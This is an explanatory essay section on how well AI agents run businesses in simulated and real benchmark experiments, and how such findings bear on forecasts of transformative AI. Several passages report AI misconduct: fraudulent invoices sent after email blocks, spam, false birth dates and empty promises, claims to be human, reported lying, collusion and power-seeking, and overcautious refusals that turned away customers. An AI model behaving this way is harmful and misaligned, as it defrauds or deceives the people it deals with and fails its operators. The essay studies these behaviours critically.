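The work that accountability creates is harder to count. Most of these laws require a person to take responsibility for the work but not to do it, and signing takes a few seconds. If the signer faces little risk, one person could sign for many agents, and the requirement would hardly slow automation. If she could lose her license or go to prison, she will want to understand what she is signing, and may spend days checking a report that an AI wrote in minutes.

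## Organizational competence: what happens when AI runs a whole business

How closely people need to check an AI's work depends partly on how well the AI handles the conditions around a task, such as missing facts, slow colleagues and changed plans. Most tests of AI measure little of this. A few researchers have instead put AI agents in charge of entire businesses, some simulated and some real.

### What most benchmarks leave out

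In Barres and colleagues' terms, finding employees' service dates after a merger is technically easy but organizationally difficult, because the facts are hard to get. They give a similar example from a hospital, where a nurse can easily give a routine dose of medication, but only after a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it.

They divide organizational difficulty into six dimensions, and examined how many of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to include each one in their tasks, setting or grading:

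| Dimension | What it concerns | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the work depends on other people's activities | 19 (4%) |
| Information structure | Who holds the necessary knowledge, and whether sources agree | 66 (13%) |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | 27 (5%) |
| Temporal structure | When things must happen, and in what order | 34 (7%) |
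| Incentive structure | Whether people want different things, and what they stand to gain or lose | 44 (8%) |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | 45 (9%) |

The employee in the merger example faces scattered information and a deadline. She would also face conflicting incentives if the outside consultant wanted to hide an earlier mistake, and a changing environment if the companies amended the merger agreement while she was working.

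Only 118 of the benchmarks (23 percent) are presented as tests of any of the six dimensions, and about half of those as tests of just one. The share presented as testing at least one has risen from 2 percent (1 in 49) among benchmarks published before 2023 to 33 percent among those from 2026, although part of the increase reflects which benchmarks the public indexes include.

Even benchmarks that include a dimension usually cover little of it. Two benchmarks involve tacit knowledge, and four involve knowledge that colleagues hold. All 27 that include authority cover only the formal right to decide, not what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none of the six dimensions, because the agent works alone and receives its materials at the start.

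Tests with a more organizational focus do exist. Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference benchmarks, selected because they looked organizational or used games, and 77 percent claimed to cover at least one dimension. But AI companies rarely report results on such tests, and people rarely use them to follow progress.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, classified the benchmarks. It had to support every positive answer with a quotation, and when the researchers ran it again on 40 benchmarks, it gave the same answer 94 percent of the time. Its answers were consistent, but a person might have classified the benchmarks differently. The model worked from descriptions of the benchmarks, which may omit some of what the tests contain. But even if it had missed half of the benchmarks with organizational features, most benchmarks would still have none. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor,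 whose business includes AI evaluation, so their employer could benefit from demand for new tests.

The audit doesn't show how well AI would do on the missing dimensions. τ²-bench, a benchmark Barres helped create, gives some indication of how AI handles interdependence. When a customer-service agent had to guide a user through some steps instead of doing everything itself, its success rate fell by 18 percent with GPT-4.1 and 25 percent with o4-mini, two older OpenAI models.

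### A simulated software company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has each AI agent run a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent tries to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for development and support, and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it must infer both from sales records, cancellations and simulated social media posts. Money it spends today may bring in revenue only weeks later, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

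Sixteen models had three runs each. Only three finished with more than $1 million even in their best run, and none did as well as a simple program that followed fixed rules:

| Manager | Cash at the end of best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | n/a |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
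| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |

The program never changed its prices. It sold to one group of customers, spent $6,000 a day improving the product for them and $750 a day advertising to them, and bought more computing capacity when use increased. A reader might conclude that the best AI models manage a company worse than a few lines of code do.

But the comparison was unfair to the models. Chen and colleagues tested 24 versions of the program on the same random seed (the number that determines a simulation's chance events) as the agents, then reported the best version. The program's designers could also look up in the simulator which advertising channel worked best for its customers, while the agents had to work this out from their sales. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent a larger share of their advertising money on the best channel than the 20 percent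 expected from guessing, but the program spent all of its advertising money there.

The program's result shows that a simple strategy could turn the starting $1 million into at least $15.8 million in this simulation, and that no agent found one as good. The result doesn't show whether such a program could beat the agents in a market its designers had never seen. To find out, the researchers would have to choose the program on some seeds, test it on others and hide the advertising data from it.

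Final cash is also an odd measure of how well someone runs a company. In its best run, Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Both had built a large customer base early, collected the money and let the business run down. This is a sensible plan for an agent that knows the simulation ends on day 500, but organizational competence is the ability to keep an organization going. Of the three successful models, only Fable 5 still had customers in the final week.

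The models' scores on programming tasks would not have predicted these differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Fable 5 scored 95 percent, Opus 4.8 88.6 percent and Opus 4.7 87.6 percent, according to Digital Applied (2026). The two Opus models scored only a point apart, yet one made $1.4 million in its best run and the other lost more than $900,000.

Some of that gap may be luck, since the best of three runs is an unreliable measure. When Chen and colleagues first published results in June 2026, GPT-5.5 was one of three models to finish above $1 million. In their later results, its best completed run ended with $33,000, although it had held $6.6 million at one point. They may have changed the simulation or run the model again, but forecasters should not rely much on the exact ranking in either case.

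The software around a model also affects its performance. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in the researchers' simple set-up. They took far fewer steps per simulated day in those tools, perhaps because the tools' instructions are written for programming. Some of a model's apparent incompetence may therefore be due to poorly suited software.

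### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, uses a simpler simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds.

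By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs found that the best models get good prices from suppliers and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which is long enough for an agent that gradually loses track of its plans to fail.

The two simulations rank some models in opposite orders. Opus 4.7 ended with $10,937 on Vending-Bench 2, almost twice Fable 5's roughly $5,700, but Fable 5 did far better on CEO-Bench. The tests may have given Fable 5 different amounts of time to reason. They also reward different things. As Chen and colleagues point out, an agent running a vending machine can repeat what works once it has found good suppliers and products, whereas one running the software company has to make large investments that pay off much later. Running a business may not be a single ability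 that one score could measure.

A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier may reward promises that no real one would believe. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* lists collusion, lying and attempts to gain power among the behaviors Andon has seen in its work with agents. A real firm that lied to its suppliers might do very well in its first year and then be unable to find anyone willing to deal with it.

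Agents can also detect that they are in a simulation, which makes it hard to know whether they would behave the same way with real customers. Andon has begun to copy real businesses into simulations partly for this reason.

### A shop in an office and a café in Stockholm

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic considered this a good preliminary test because the business was fairly simple. Claudius still lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

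Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went much better. Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had software to track customers and orders. It also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Losing weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic thinks that making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes, and compares procedures to an institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. Levitt and March similarly argue that organizations store lessons in routines. But the improvement is only partly evidence of the AI's own competence, because people drew the lesson from Claudius's first attempt and wrote the procedure, and because customers had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

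Giving Claudius a boss helped less. Another agent, Seymour Cash, served as chief executive and set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic says Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, was more useful, probably because its work was clearly separate.

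Most of the remaining mistakes would be hard to predict from a list of a shopkeeper's tasks. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 American law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Claudius also believed an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that one of his colleagues had become the real chief executive.

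People corrected these mistakes, stocked the shelves and approved purchases. They had also set many of the traps, since Anthropic's staff enjoyed testing the shop. An ordinary shop would have fewer customers trying to fool it, but those customers would not step in to prevent the damage.

By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson had come to doubt that humans could run the office shop much better than the AI, he told Fortune (2026). He knows the shop well, but his company operates it, and he did not compare it with a similar shop run by a human.

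Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on its success after two weeks. Google's Gemini later lost $6,000 running the café, according to ZenML, and Andon replaced it with a GPT model. The two busy weeks weren't evidence that the café was profitable, and the later loss isn't strong evidence of incompetence, since many new cafés lose money at first.

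### Fifteen real businesses

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, agents had to come up with a business as well as run it. Three models each started five companies on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 apiece, and had 77 hours to make a profit from real customers. All 15 companies lost money.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email, and its agent could create other agents to help. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to sell them things. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

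Companies and researchers regularly publish task scores for the same models. Surge AI, for example, tests whether they can answer professional questions by working through spreadsheets:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Median loss | Spreadsheet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $64 | 29.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $134 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $273 | 43.1% |

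The three models' business ranking was the exact reverse of their spreadsheet ranking. This may be a coincidence, because with only three models an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The business ranking also depends on using profit as the measure. If Andon Labs had ranked the models by sales, Fable 5.2 would have come first, as it did against GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work.

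GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per company on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and made 21 requests for human help. It also turned away customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every model. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the best strategy, but that Andon Labs thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

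Fable 5.2 sold funeral programs and the reports builders need for energy permits, among other things. It refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice entered one and also promised customers things it did not yet have.

On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 does acceptable work on 41.3 percent of freelance projects, all of which a client had already defined and ordered. When it acted as a founder, it had to decide what to offer and find people who wanted it, and it made only 11 sales across five companies. The difference suggests that finding customers is a separate obstacle from doing the work, although the comparison is imperfect because products that an agent can invent and deliver within a day differ from ordinary freelance projects.

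### How much the losses show

Nobody gave the same task to people, so the 15 losses out of 15 don't show how AI compares with human founders. A human founder with $1,000 and 77 hours would probably lose money too.

According to Faisal's figures, Fable 5.2 turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4 percent for typical businesses that people run. The agent therefore seems to have sold less effectively than people usually do. At 4 percent, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. Its five companies spent about $1,710, so together they would still have lost around $70 within the time limit, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfill.

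The typical rate includes established businesses, so it may be too high a standard for a new one. The 1.7 percent is also based on only 11 sales, so Fable's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent.

Seventy-seven hours is very little time to judge a business, since most spend money before they earn any. In the best CEO-Bench run, Fable 5 had only about $626,000 of its original $1 million left on day 30. An evaluator who stopped the run then would have called it a failure, but it finished with $12.6 million.

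However, the MMM-Bench companies might not have become profitable even with more time. Fable 5.2 spent about $156 for every sale, and each sale brought in about $63. The companies could have made a profit only if much of that spending was on one-time purchases, or if the agent had learned to advertise more efficiently.

The ban on contacting strangers may also have been a handicap, since many founders find their first customers that way. But agents without such a ban have done no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and wrote to them. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours.

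In an earlier experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working phone app with 61 users. According to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent's engineering was impressive, but it spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent could do the job's programming tasks, but the business needed customers.

Luck is harder to rule out with five companies per model. Fable's funeral program company lost $503, about half of Fable's total loss, and one of Astra's companies accounted for more than half of Astra's. Ranking the models by median loss gives the same order, so the ranking does not depend on these two companies. But all 15 companies operated in the same week of the holiday season, and another week might have favored other products.

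The reported losses also leave out the cost of running the models. Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 running the models for its seven agents, or about $400 each, more than the average loss of any model in MMM-Bench. A business that broke even on Andon's measure could therefore still lose money for whoever paid for the AI.

Judging agents by profit can also reward the wrong behavior. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, one of the Bottleneck agents, it sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices. If the strangers had paid, the agent would have ranked first by profit, and its owner might have faced a fraud investigation.

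Faisal reports that Andon Labs concludes the best models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. It is right that they cannot yet do this when starting a business from nothing in three days. It is hard to say how close they are without knowing how people would have done.

### Managing without colleagues

Barres and colleagues observe that the agent in Vending-Bench 2 has no coworkers, managers or approvals to deal with. The same is mostly true of CEO-Bench and MMM-Bench. The software company in CEO-Bench has no developers who might resign or argue about what to build. It has only a development budget, and when the agent spends more, the product improves according to a formula. The simulation also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors.

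These tests therefore cover decisions about customers, prices and spending much more than getting people to work together. An agent that did well on them might choose the right stock for the wholesale firm but fail to persuade the drivers to make a third rush delivery.

The results are most relevant to organizations without people, where an agent has to find customers, notice its own mistakes and decide what to do next. A high count of automatable tasks currently makes AI look closer to running such organizations than it is. The results are a much weaker guide to how an agent would do as one employee among many. An agent that cannot find customers may still be very useful in a firm whose sales staff find them.

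Tests with colleagues are less common. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm from 2024, an agent has to talk to simulated coworkers, for instance to persuade one to cut a request that would exceed the budget. Models at the time did badly on tasks that required chatting with coworkers. But the coworkers are also played by language models, which may be easier to persuade than people with their own careers and grudges. The San Francisco store where Claude managed real employees is a more realistic test, but a single store cannot show how often such an arrangement would work.

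### Progress on repeated tests

Vending-Bench 2 provides the clearest evidence of progress because Andon Labs gives each new model the same job. Average final balances for two series of models were:

| OpenAI | Balance | Anthropic | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

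OpenAI's result doubled over three models. The last change in Anthropic's results is much smaller than the margin of error. Across all companies, Andon Labs finds that the best balance has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month.

At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's balance would take about 19 months to double, whereas the length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But one vending machine has a limited number of customers, so its profits cannot keep doubling however good the manager becomes. The difference in doubling times therefore doesn't show that business ability is improving five times more slowly.

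The best models score so close to the maximum on some task tests that those tests can't measure much further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. But Snorkel AI lists the same model at 34.2 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional assignments.

The real businesses have also improved, though their conditions kept changing. As of August 2025, none of Andon's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) attributes this to weak long-term planning and a habit of pleasing customers. By December, the office shops rarely had a losing week. In September 2026, seven models sold nothing in Bottleneck's experiment. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales in about the same length of time that winter, but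 it started with more than three times as much money and had a working way to take payments.

Agents seem to have learned to run a small office shop with regular customers, set procedures and human helpers well before they could start a business from nothing. An established wholesaler would offer an agent many of the same advantages, but it would also have suppliers who expect to be paid on time and drivers who could quit.

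## Forecasts of transformative AI: how far task counts should be corrected

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, so it would reach far beyond office shops and wholesalers. Many forecasts of its arrival start from a count of tasks, so an error in the count can change the predicted date.

How far a task count should be corrected depends on what is being forecast. Forecasts may be about what AI could do if someone set it up well, how much organizations let it do, or how much more the economy produces as a result. For example, AI might be able to handle a wholesaler's purchasing in 2027, do so at most wholesalers by 2032, and add noticeably to national output only after suppliers and customers had changed too. People who give different dates may therefore be forecasting different things, and may not disagree.

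### Task shares in growth models

The simplest way to turn a task count into an economic forecast is to multiply the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work, as the economist Daron Acemoglu did in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). If AI affected 5 percent of work by value and made it 15 percent cheaper, for example, the economy would save 0.75 percent.

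Acemoglu's early, low estimate was that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) recount in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

In other growth models, such as Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises as computing power grows and algorithms improve. Some of the extra output then pays for more computing power, which automates more tasks. Growth can become explosive once the share approaches 100 percent.

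These models depend heavily on which work they count toward 100 percent automation. If the list omits the work of fitting tasks together, a model can reach 100 percent while people still have to do that work.

### Growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti drop the assumption that gains from separate tasks simply add up. Leaving aside a term for general productivity, they calculate total output Y from the output of each task, Y₁ to Yₙ:

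Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α₁ is the weight of the first task, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. The scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output however much the economy produces of the others.

If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes a weighted harmonic mean, like the one Imas, Koh and Legg used for a firm's competence. Suppose all tasks start with an output of 1, and AI then makes the output of some of them unlimited while the rest stay the same:

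| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Total output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | Unlimited |

Automating the first half of the tasks doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. The first row matches a result Jones and Tonetti presented in February. Balsinde (2026) reports in *Past Automation and Future AI* that, by their calculation, infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise national output by only about 2 percent.

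In the table, everyone stays at their old task. If ten workers each did one of ten tasks and AI took over nine, all ten could move to the last task. Output would then be 100 times its original level instead of 10 times, but it would still be limited.

A few slow tasks can also end a boom. Suppose the output of nine tasks doubles every year while the output of a tenth grows 1 percent a year. Total output rises by 82 percent in the first year but only 1.5 percent in the eleventh, although the output of the nine tasks is still doubling. A forecaster who extended the first few years' growth would greatly overestimate later output.

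Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950 and ran it forward. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. They call these numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they describe as "heroic".

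*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same kind of formula to argue for faster change. If the last tasks are worth the most, automating tasks at a steady rate produces larger and larger gains. The paper concludes that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth. Both papers treat the last tasks as decisive but disagree about how long they will take to automate.

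Organizational work could plausibly be a weak link. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. If AI could do everything at the wholesale firm except settle disputes between the sales staff and the drivers, those disputes would limit how much the firm could grow.

But organizations can also eliminate weak links. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, so they treat a tractor as a new way to do an existing task, tilling the soil. They do not allow for a task becoming unnecessary, as film splicing did at CEWE. Their model may therefore exaggerate how long the last few tasks would hold back a redesigned firm.

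### From time horizons to automated researchers

Forecasts of automated AI research have often used time horizons instead of task shares. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, originally extrapolated METR's horizons to predict an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

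To forecast a date, someone has to decide how long a horizon such an AI would need. In early 2026, one of the forecasters reduced his requirement from three years to one, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier.

By August, the forecasters had lost confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred instead to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift measures something closer to organizational competence than a horizon does, because engineers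 get it while working with colleagues on real projects. However, most available figures are based on engineers' own impressions.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of reaching that point before 2029. In November, they also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

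Most of the several forecasting methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method gave late 2027 by extending a graph of how much of Anthropic's research and development work AI does at various levels of automation. Because this method counts tasks, its date would be too early if the remaining tasks were the ones that coordinate the others.

Their main evidence, though, was a study of a real organization. For 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models reduced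 the estimate to 1.4 times.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A correction for organizational work

A forecaster who still wants to use time horizons could assume that organizational work needs a longer one. The delay is then the number of doublings needed to make up the difference, multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

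delay = log₂(F) × D

In Naam's data from OpenAI and Google, the horizon had to be 33 and 41 times longer. Running an organization is probably harder than the work he examined, so suppose it requires a horizon 100 times longer. Reaching that takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 53 if it doubles every eight.

| Horizon must be longer by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 8 months each |
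|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 27 months |
| 40 | 5.3 | 21 months | 43 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 53 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 months | 80 months |

Someone who expected AI to be capable enough at well-specified work by July 2027 and applied a correction factor of 100 would expect it to start running organizations between October 2029 and December 2031.

The delay is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the factor. A tenfold error in the factor, from 100 to 1,000, would raise the delay from 27 to 40 months, while a twofold error in the doubling time, from four months to eight, would raise it to 53. Both doubling times are plausible. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over a longer period. With a factor of 100, these give delays of about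 30, 40 and 46 months.

Progress could also speed up. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the delay would be about 20 months instead of 27. Lifland and his colleagues note that people disagree strongly about how much of a speedup to expect, and that this can lead to vastly different forecasts.

These figures all assume that AI's organizational ability improves as fast as the length of the tasks it can do. Suppose instead that the length of the well-specified tasks it can do doubles every four months, and the length of the organizational tasks every eight. Over 27 months, the gap between the two would grow from a factor of 100 to about 1,000. The ability to run organizations would fall further behind every year, rather than staying 27 months behind.

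The correction fails altogether if organizational competence is unrelated to task length, and there is some reason to suspect that it is. In about half of the job families they studied, Mertens and colleagues found no clear relationship between how long a task takes a person and how often AI succeeds at it. Across all their data, AI's success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer, so something other than length must explain most of the failures.

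An agent at the wholesale firm may fail because it doesn't know that the drivers distrust the sales staff. Being able to work for a month without losing track of its plan would not give it that knowledge. On the hardest dimension of teamwork in the test of 19 models, GPT-6 Astra scored no better than a much weaker model. If organizational competence followed that pattern, no number of doublings would be enough.

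A forecaster could also correct too much. For jobs that one AI system can do in place of a team, like moving Bun to a new programming language, the right correction factor may be close to 1.

### The organization that AI would have to run first

An AI laboratory differs from most organizations in ways that favor automation. Nearly all its research is digital, researchers can test many ideas within hours or days, and the people who use the tools also build them. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have to persuade suppliers to change their ordering systems before an agent can run an experiment. So the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere might hardly delay AI research.

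A laboratory's work is still messy, however, as Naam's data show, so a forecast based on horizons alone would need a correction for laboratories too. With a factor of 40 and a doubling time of four months, the correction would be about 21 months.

Adding those 21 months to the November forecast would be a mistake, though, because the forecast is based mainly on the observed pace of progress at Anthropic. If missing context or slow colleagues held Anthropic's agents back, that pace already reflects it.

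Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers roughly tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. Better models come partly from more computing power for training and partly from better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its usual path, the researchers' contribution has to grow by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because ideas also become harder to find.

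In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about twelve times as fast. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speedup is different from hiring ten times as many people, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. The speedup is more like giving each researcher ten days of work time for every calendar day. If she is right, AI may have sped up Anthropic's work more than any amount of hiring could have, partly because faster researchers do not need more colleagues to coordinate with.

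### Computing power, judgment and review

Karthik Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI explains most of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labor if computing power for experiments stays on trend. If that computing power is also twice its trend, twice as much labor is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would be foolish not to give them more computing power. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

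Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also thinks the staff's estimates are implausible. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of them to losing its best models. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of the team's computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that these answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

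That comparison probably understates the total effect of AI, since the baseline was GPT-5.2, which was already a useful model, rather than working without AI. It also concerns a different company. But people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

Research judgment may be another limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. For now, people set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI expects smaller gains in the overall speed of research than in coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

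OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly across research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models). If a project needs both kinds of work, the average success rate is a poor guide to how often AI could finish it alone.

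Even good work may have to wait for a person to check it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study covered by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software because human review absorbed the gains. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the report alarming but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which someone would need to settle this dispute.

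A Superhuman AI Researcher might not be able to run a whole AI laboratory, which also has to negotiate for computing power, deal with governments, and sell to customers. But automated research could shorten the delay in automating other work. If it reduced the doubling time for organizational work from eight months to four, the correction for a factor of 100 would fall from 53 months to 27.

Tadepalli questions this last step. To become better than experts at virtually everything, AI may need data from fields outside AI research, and a laboratory cannot produce that data by running more experiments. Faster research might help an agent learn more from records of a wholesaler's dealings with its suppliers, but someone would still have to collect those records, and some of the dealings would take years to happen.

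### When organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effect on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such obstacles as permanent. They ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance through more simulation or reformed regulation, and they criticize people who regard existing institutions as fixed. Their view therefore allows for AI to have very large effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

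Lifland and his colleagues assume that AI can become transformative in capability by speeding up work inside a few companies, whatever the rest of the economy does. Kapoor and colleagues assume that AI's effects depend on adoption by hospitals, firms and governments, most of which change slowly. Both groups could be right if AI replaced the best researchers in 2027 but most wholesalers still employed buyers in 2035.

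But they disagree about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If this gap persists, extrapolating from METR's estimate of progress on well-defined tasks would give too early a date even for an AI laboratory. If new models close the gap, Kapoor and colleagues' argument would rest mainly on slow adoption, which firms built around AI can partly avoid.

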